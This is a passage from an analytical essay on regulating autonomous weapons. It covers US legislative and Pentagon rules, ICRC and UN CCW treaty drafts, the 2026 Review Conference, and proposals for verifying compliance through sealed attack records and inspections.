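- include a way to intervene or end an engagement;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.

These rules mostly concern supervision. The article mentions no limit on types of target, area or duration, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Requiring a way to end every engagement could rule out some narrow weapons. Nobody can recall a BONUS submunition, for instance, so its legality would depend on whether the law counted it as autonomous.

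The record-keeping rule would be harder for opaque weapons to meet. A weapon that uses a neural network can store the image and the score the network gave it, but those records may not show the "logic" in a form an investigator could use.

The draft's only categorical ban is on using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. It based the draft mainly on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and added parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Democrats wrote both bills, but the committee's Republican majority accepted the draft.

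The House passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, but its announcement did not list which Senate provisions had survived. The June rules are therefore best read as a proposal, not law. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on standards for networked autonomous weapons used against small drones and on autonomy in uncrewed vessels. Another section covers the availability of annual reports from the Pentagon's operational testing office, which has been in dispute since July.

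### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

While Congress was negotiating, the Pentagon was trying to speed up approvals. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo dated 5 November on weapons and other equipment for stopping drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials must record any delay or refusal of a request to use this equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's defences against drones.

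Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. It makes sense to consider the risk of waiting, since drones have appeared over American bases in growing numbers and slow approval can leave soldiers exposed. But the memo accounts only for that risk, because blocking a weapon that might hit a light aircraft creates a report of inaction, while approving it creates no report of the danger to the aircraft.

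Legal reviews continue under the memo. The first version referred to a "fielding review" coordinated with the help of a deputy general counsel. The corrected version dropped that line and sent completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. It is unclear from the public account whether this changed the substance of any review or only who handles the paperwork.

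Under Directive 3000.09, a supervised gun that shoots down drones over a staffed base can already skip senior review. The legal review and the weapon's tests are then the main checks before it enters service, and the memo gives the officials responsible for them a reason to avoid saying no.

### The ICRC's proposals

The ICRC wants a treaty that would replace some of these national decisions with common rules. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

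The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) offers exact wording for the second ban. States could not develop or use a weapon if "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" triggered it, or if its target profile represented a person. The quoted phrase closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. A sentry gun that fires automatically at human figures would be illegal under this rule even if it never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

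Some of the ICRC's reasons concern use outside war. It thinks armies that develop such weapons for battle might later pass them to police forces, whose rules allow lethal force only as a last resort. It also warns that armed groups and criminals could acquire or modify them.

Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits. The ICRC has proposed the following since 2021, with its 2026 paper repeating the demand about targets:

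- **Targets:** only military objectives by nature.
- **Scale:** limits on the area, the duration and the number of engagements.
- **Situations:** use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent, for example.
- **Supervision:** people must be able to watch the weapon, step in and switch it off in time.

A defensive gun at sea would easily pass most of these tests. The original Harpy would be less likely to pass the last two. The ICRC's proposals would therefore restrict some weapons that armies have used for decades, as well as the newer ones that worry most people.

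The proposals set no numerical limits on duration, area or number of strikes. A state that accepted them would still have to decide what duration was too long in each situation.

### The UN text

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. The 1996 mines protocol is part of the same treaty. In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the result might or might not become binding law.

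An earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), came close to the ICRC's list. It called for limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements that a weapon could undertake by itself. States would also have to confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and ensure that they could deactivate it in time or that it would disable itself. The weapon would not be allowed to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning in real time.

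By July 2026 the draft had lost part of this. It contained no ban on targeting people, and the restriction to military objectives by nature had gone. The ICRC complained that these omissions "significantly undermine" the text, but still called it a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations. It particularly wanted states to keep four parts:

- the broad definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system;
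- a ban on using a system if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires;
- a requirement for human judgement and control, with specific measures to put it into practice;
- testing in realistic and varied conditions, together with requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

The ban in this list overlaps with existing law, which already prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit. A state that believes its weapons are lawful could therefore accept the ban without changing any of them.

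Further changes followed in the final week. On 3 September, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair told delegates that he had deleted a paragraph because they could not agree between "shall" and "should". Some would not accept "shall", the language of treaties, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other issues.

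The chair also changed a requirement that people understand how a system works to a requirement that they be able to understand it. He said another passage essentially followed the group's 2023 report, which had called on states to limit targets, duration and scope, so some version of those limits probably remained.

The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair later said the report mainly covered a definition, existing humanitarian law, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. Austria replied that the result was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but it called the common understanding no minor feat.

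### Limits in each rule

The table includes the two UN drafts separately because the change between them affects how narrow a weapon would have to be.

| Rule | Trigger and target profile | Area | Duration | Number of strikes | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-munition exemption | A single target object for each submunition | No limit | Self-destruction and self-deactivation | At most nine per weapon | None required |
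| Article 36 review | Conditions set by each state | Conditions set by each state | Conditions set by each state | Conditions set by each state | Conditions set by each state |
| Directive 3000.09 | Easier approval for some defences against equipment | What the commander intends | What the commander intends | No fixed limit | Human judgement; live supervision for some exemptions |
| Senate draft, June 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | Monitoring, intervention and manual control |
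| ICRC's proposals | No people; only military objectives by nature | Limited, no figure | Limited, no figure | Limited, no figure | Supervision and timely deactivation |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Limited types of target; only military objects | A defined perimeter | Limited, no figure | Limited, no figure | Timely deactivation, or the weapon disables itself |
| UN draft, July 2026 | No ban on targeting people; no restriction to objectives by nature | Small enough for users to anticipate and limit the effects | Short enough for the same purpose | Few enough for the same purpose | Human judgement and control |

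Only the cluster-munition exemption sets a figure that applies to every member state. The other rules name a kind of limit, or a procedure for choosing one, and leave its size to someone else. This is sensible because any single figure would be wrong in many places. A one-hour limit, for example, may be far too long near a busy airport and needlessly short over an empty sea.

A rule that requires limits without requiring figures is easy to satisfy formally. Two officers could both say they had limited how long a weapon operates, one to ten minutes and the other to ten days. A treaty could address this by requiring the commander to set and justify a figure for each mission before activating the weapon, and requiring the weapon to stop when it reaches that limit. The December draft contained most of the elements of such a rule.

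Governments seem most willing to accept supervision as a limit, since it appears in some form in almost every row of the table. It also leaves them the most freedom, because an operator can supervise a weapon with a very broad target profile. The Patriot failures in 2003 are a good reason not to substitute supervision for limits on targets and area.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for a Review Conference, which they hold every few years to decide on future work. Supporters of a treaty wanted permission to begin negotiating one. On 21 November, according to the legal news service Jurist, the conference instead gave the expert group a mandate to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding until the drafting ends.

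This goes beyond the previous mandate, which only required the group to formulate elements. But the dispute over "shall" and "should" is likely to return in almost every paragraph, because delegates must choose wording without knowing whether the text will be law. A government that expects a voluntary declaration may accept a strict limit that it would reject in a treaty, and then oppose making the text binding because the limit is strict.

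The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty bans. Its own directive already limits the time and area in which autonomous weapons can operate, so it disagrees with treaty supporters partly about who should set such limits and whether other states could hold the United States to them. Voluntary rules are easier to revise as technology changes, and major military powers are more likely to accept them. They are also easier to drop under pressure, as the drive for faster counter-drone approvals suggests.

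Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. At the United Nations preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said that there was no convincing case for new bans or restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. He agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. Russia could then describe choosing a petrol station as a target before launch as sufficient control, and other states would have no agreed standard for objecting.

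Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol. Austria had argued at the September meeting that separate national interpretations would undermine the law, and that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. At the same meeting, Britain and China welcomed the expert group's text and asked for a mandate that every member could accept, but did not call for a treaty.

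Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The UN General Assembly called on the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate, including 66 of the CCW's 128 members, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). During the conference the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, though being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than supporting an instrument.

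The conference required consensus, so a majority was not enough. Its Swiss president defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. According to the Jurist report, the ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted and objected that it would delay a ban on weapons that target people.

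Campaigners want a two-part treaty much like the one the ICRC has proposed. Human Rights Watch, which helped to found Stop Killer Robots, wants it to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that inherently operate without meaningful human control, and to require such control over all others. Like the Pentagon's "appropriate", "meaningful" is open to interpretation, so the treaty's effect would depend heavily on whether it also specified limits on targets, area and time.

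States that want a stronger text could negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions after consensus inside it had produced weaker rules or none. Each treaty contains a ban that the major military powers would probably have blocked, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both. Russia said in September that moving the discussion on autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive, but a treaty without Russia could still change what its members buy, sell and allow on their territory.

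## Could outsiders check that a weapon stays within its limits?

A government can check its own weapons thoroughly because its engineers have the source code, its testers have the trial results, and its commanders know which settings the crews use. A rival government has none of this, so it has to decide whether to believe a state that may be lying, or may be honest but unwilling to show its evidence. An investigator who arrives after a strike only has to find out what one weapon did on one occasion.

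Even without the owner's help, investigators can sometimes check that a weapon stays within its limits. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, for example, Ukrainian experts could read a Molniya drone's code because it was unencrypted, but Russia could easily start encrypting such code.

*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes verification as a process in which states watch one another with satellites and other intelligence, exchange declarations, admit inspectors, and then judge whether the evidence fits the agreement. Satellites and inspections can reveal much less about autonomous weapons than about missiles, so more depends on that judgement.

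### Weapons that differ only in software

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. No comparable instrument exists for software. A drone that waits for an operator's command and one that attacks by itself may have the same airframe, camera and computer. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for a group of scientists who want such weapons banned, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warn that turning the first into the second "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

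Inspectors could ask to read the code, but Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that armed forces would consider this far too intrusive. Even if armed forces agreed, they could upload a different version after the inspectors left. Inspectors could also look at a vehicle's visible equipment. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, notes that a vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator is probably autonomous, but a vehicle with a link may be autonomous too.

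Honest states also have reasons for secrecy. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) observes that the openness that would reassure a rival can also expose a state's own weaknesses. For example, if a state published the list of radar signals its munitions attack, its enemies would learn which of their radars were safe.

Gubrud and Altmann expect that a state would struggle to hide the development of powerful autonomous weapons, because such weapons need large-scale testing. This is plausible for a swarm meant to destroy a fleet, but less so for a plywood drone with a computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

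### Which limits an outsider could see

Limits that depend on a weapon's physical construction leave evidence that an inspector can measure. Limits that exist as settings mostly don't.

| Limit | What an outsider could check | How the owner could exceed it later |
|---|---|---|
| Range and endurance | Size, weight and fuel capacity | Fit a bigger tank or battery |
| Number of strikes | Warheads or ammunition carried | Load more, or use more weapons |
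| Fixed mounting | Foundations, on a visit or perhaps by satellite | Move the weapon, which others may notice |
| Type of sensor | The sensor itself, on close inspection | Fit another sensor |
| Target profile | Only what the sensor is able to detect | Load new software |
| Time limit and zone | Only the most that fuel and range allow | Change a setting |
| Human supervision | Whether a console and a radio link exist | Switch mode, or leave the console empty |

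Existing treaties concentrate on physical features. The American and Russian missile treaties required each side to report the dimensions of its missiles and bombers, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). European states have exchanged photographs of their weapons, along with the weight and gun calibre of their tanks. Altmann suggests a similar exchange for remotely controlled weapons.

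Physical evidence often supports only a loose limit. Suppose a munition carries enough fuel to fly for an hour at 120 kilometres an hour, and its owner declares that a timer ends every flight after ten minutes, which limits it to 20 kilometres. An inspector who measures the tank can confirm only that the munition cannot fly further than 120 kilometres. That radius encloses 36 times the area of the declared one, and only the timer keeps the munition within the smaller area. The owner could make its promise far more credible by fitting a smaller tank, but it would lose the option of longer flights.

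### A munition that must not target people

Suppose a state declares that its new munition attacks armoured vehicles and cannot target a person on foot.

An inspector could open a weapon and list its sensors. If they responded only to a property that vehicles have and people lack, such as a large mass of metal, a declaration that the weapon attacks only vehicles would be believable as long as nobody changed the hardware. An infrared camera detects people as well as engines, so with that sensor only the software would keep the weapon from attacking pedestrians. The warhead is weaker evidence, because a heavy armour-piercing charge is far more than is needed to kill one person but would still kill them.

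In a test demonstration, the owner could send munitions over a range containing vehicles and heated dummies. If they passed 300 dummies without attacking any, the rule of three would put the rate of such attacks below about 1% in those conditions. A single attack on a dummy would disprove the declaration. Inspectors would need to pick the munitions at random from storage and place the dummies themselves, so that the owner couldn't prepare a special version for the day. Even then, the result would apply only to the software in the tested munitions.

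Records could show what happened in combat, but only after any harm was done. If a munition killed a pedestrian, a reliable record might show whether it had selected that person or had dived at a nearby vehicle and missed. Because the munition destroys itself, it would have to transmit the record before impact, over a radio link that it may not have.

If a weapon relies on software to prevent an attack, none of these methods can establish that it "cannot" carry one out. A declaration that the weapon "contains no sensor that can detect a person" would be much better, because inspectors could check it.

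### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann's solution is to stop trying to prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode. Inspectors would instead check afterwards whether a person had controlled each attack. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
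2. Software turns the part of the record around the attack into a hash, a short code that works as a seal. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. A "glass box" at the control station stores the code and the time. The name reflects its open design, which anyone may examine.
4. A second glass box on the weapon stores the time of firing and a code for the weapon's own data. It also receives the control station's code over the radio link.
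5. An international organisation collects the codes during inspections or through a secure connection.
6. Months later, the organisation asks for the full records of some attacks, chosen at random or because of a suspicion. It computes the codes again and compares them with the ones it holds.

If the codes match, nobody has altered the record since the attack. The two times should show that the command came before the shot, and the control station's code in the weapon's box shows that the station and the weapon were in contact.

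The state keeps the video and tactical data until the organisation asks for them, by which time they should have lost most of their military value. As Gubrud and Altmann say, the codes would be only "strings of gibberish" to a thief, but the times stored with them would reveal how many attacks a state had made and when.

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. He leaves munitions that destroy themselves and automatic defences such as Phalanx for further work.

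The scheme would need changes before it could check narrow limits. It verifies that a person chose the target, but a narrow weapon may lawfully strike a target that no person chose. The control station would instead have to seal a record of the zone, the deadline and the version of the target profile at activation, and the weapon would have to seal the time, place and sensor data of each strike. Investigators could then compare the strike with the limits.

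A strike can pass this check and still kill civilians by mistake. On 28 February 2026 an American Tomahawk missile destroyed a primary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a press investigation that attributed the strike to old data still listing the school as a military compound. If the investigation is right, a sealed record would have shown that the weapon did what people had told it to do.

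### How a state might cheat

The simplest way to cheat would be to seal a false record. A matching code proves only that nobody changed the record after it was sealed. Software could choose every target while an officer pressed a button each time, and the video would look much like real human control. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove a command was a particular person's action.

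A state could also leave some weapons off the register and without glass boxes, or claim that it had lost records it wanted to hide. Jamming would make that claim believable, because if it cut the link before the control station's code reached the weapon, an honest state's records would have the same gap as a cheating state's.

Altmann lists signs that could prompt an inquiry, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. Witnesses and online videos could provide other signs.

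Random checks would help against a state that cheats often. About 2,200 Molniya-2 launches were reported in September 2025. If inspectors examined 1% of that many launches each month, they would review 22 records. Assuming that the record of any launch that broke the rules would show the violation, they would have almost a two-in-three chance of catching a state that broke the rules in 100 launches that month, but only about a one-in-ten chance if it did so in ten. If the state committed ten violations every month for a year, the chance of catching it would rise to about 70%. Altmann acknowledges that cheating and the defences against it still need systematic study.

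### Newer proposals

Formal inspections are unlikely soon. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report at the November Review Conference. Ways of checking weapons without a treaty are therefore more attractive.

Patton and Podvig propose "demonstrative verification", in which a state proves on its own initiative that it is keeping a promise. In one example, a state promises to leave some missile silos empty. It makes a cryptographically sealed declaration, a public random number helps to select a silo, and the state opens that silo for satellites to photograph. They wrote about nuclear weapons and space, but a government could adapt the idea by sealing a list of its drone attacks and using a public random number to select which records to release a year later. Altmann suggests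 something similar, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes giving each warhead a sealed "passport" that records its movements and maintenance. The design relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that data obeys a rule without revealing the data. A state might use one to prove that a strike fell inside a sealed zone without disclosing either location, but the proof would not establish where the strike fell if the weapon had recorded a false position. The passports also hide how many warheads exist, so a similar design might keep sealed attack records from revealing how many attacks a state had made.

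Tamper-evident logging is already a routine engineering technique. *A Systematic Security Testing Approach for InterUSS-based environments* (2026), a paper on civil drone traffic, calls for hash chains and storage that nobody can overwrite. Each entry in a hash chain contains a code computed from the previous entry, so deleting an entry breaks the chain.

Special hardware could in theory give assurances before an attack. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor that can prove how the chip is being used. States might use these chips to show that their drones need a human decision. Aarne and Petrie call the military version "quite speculative". They don't know how to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war begins, or how a rival could check the installation without learning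 too much about the drone.

Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to find out whether limits on computing power could restrain military AI, since inspectors can measure computing power. Such limits might work for large models that help to run a war, but they probably wouldn't catch a small vehicle recogniser, judging by the Molniya's cheap computer.

### Does a treaty need inspectors?

Altmann argues that verification matters because even an honest state may secretly keep forbidden weapons if it fears that a rival is doing so. Verification also affects whether a treaty can win approval at home, and it was a major point of dispute when the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999.

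The Biological Weapons Convention supports his view. It has no formal verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against adding inspections because it feared for its trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Companies that make targeting software would have at least as much to protect.

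But some treaties have worked with very little checking. The protocol on blinding lasers has no compliance measures, yet Gubrud and Altmann themselves list it among the agreements that states regularly respect. CNAS attributes its success partly to its narrow scope. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, so they gave up little. The ICRC adds that states agreed on the ban before blinding lasers were in wide use. Autonomous weapons are already in use, and many armies consider them valuable, which weakens the comparison.

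The mine ban is a closer parallel because mines were useful and common. Member states must report on the stocks they are destroying and pass laws against violations, and they can request an inquiry if they suspect a violation. Gubrud and Altmann regard the campaigners' Landmine Monitor as the treaty's real verification mechanism. Outsiders can monitor the ban because mines stay in the ground and injure people whom hospitals and journalists can count. A drone strike also leaves victims and wreckage, but these may not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

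The Chemical Weapons Convention relies far more on inspection. Its inspectors visit declared factories and storage sites, take samples and audit records, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes. Members can also demand a surprise "challenge" inspection of a suspected violator, though none has done so. Sampling works because chemical agents leave traces a laboratory can identify, but inspectors who copied a weapon's software would learn only what was installed at that moment.

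Few recent arms control treaties provide for independent verification. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These figures reflect what governments were willing to accept and don't measure how well the treaties worked. Wan and colleagues consider agreements without oversight fragile, but they would still prefer willing states to write a treaty now, in a forum that doesn't require consensus, and they expect its standards to spread.

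CNAS suggests a useful test: whether other states can see enough to check compliance without special access. They may need a formal verification system for weapons that a rival can develop in secret, while ordinary intelligence may be enough for other weapons. By this test, a treaty could rely on satellites and routine visits to check fixed guns, and require sealed records only for mobile weapons whose limits exist only in software.

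Altmann also warns that governments have sometimes called a treaty unverifiable to avoid opposing it openly. A government that sincerely doubts that a treaty could be verified could help build and test glass boxes before any treaty exists, at little cost and without giving up any weapons.
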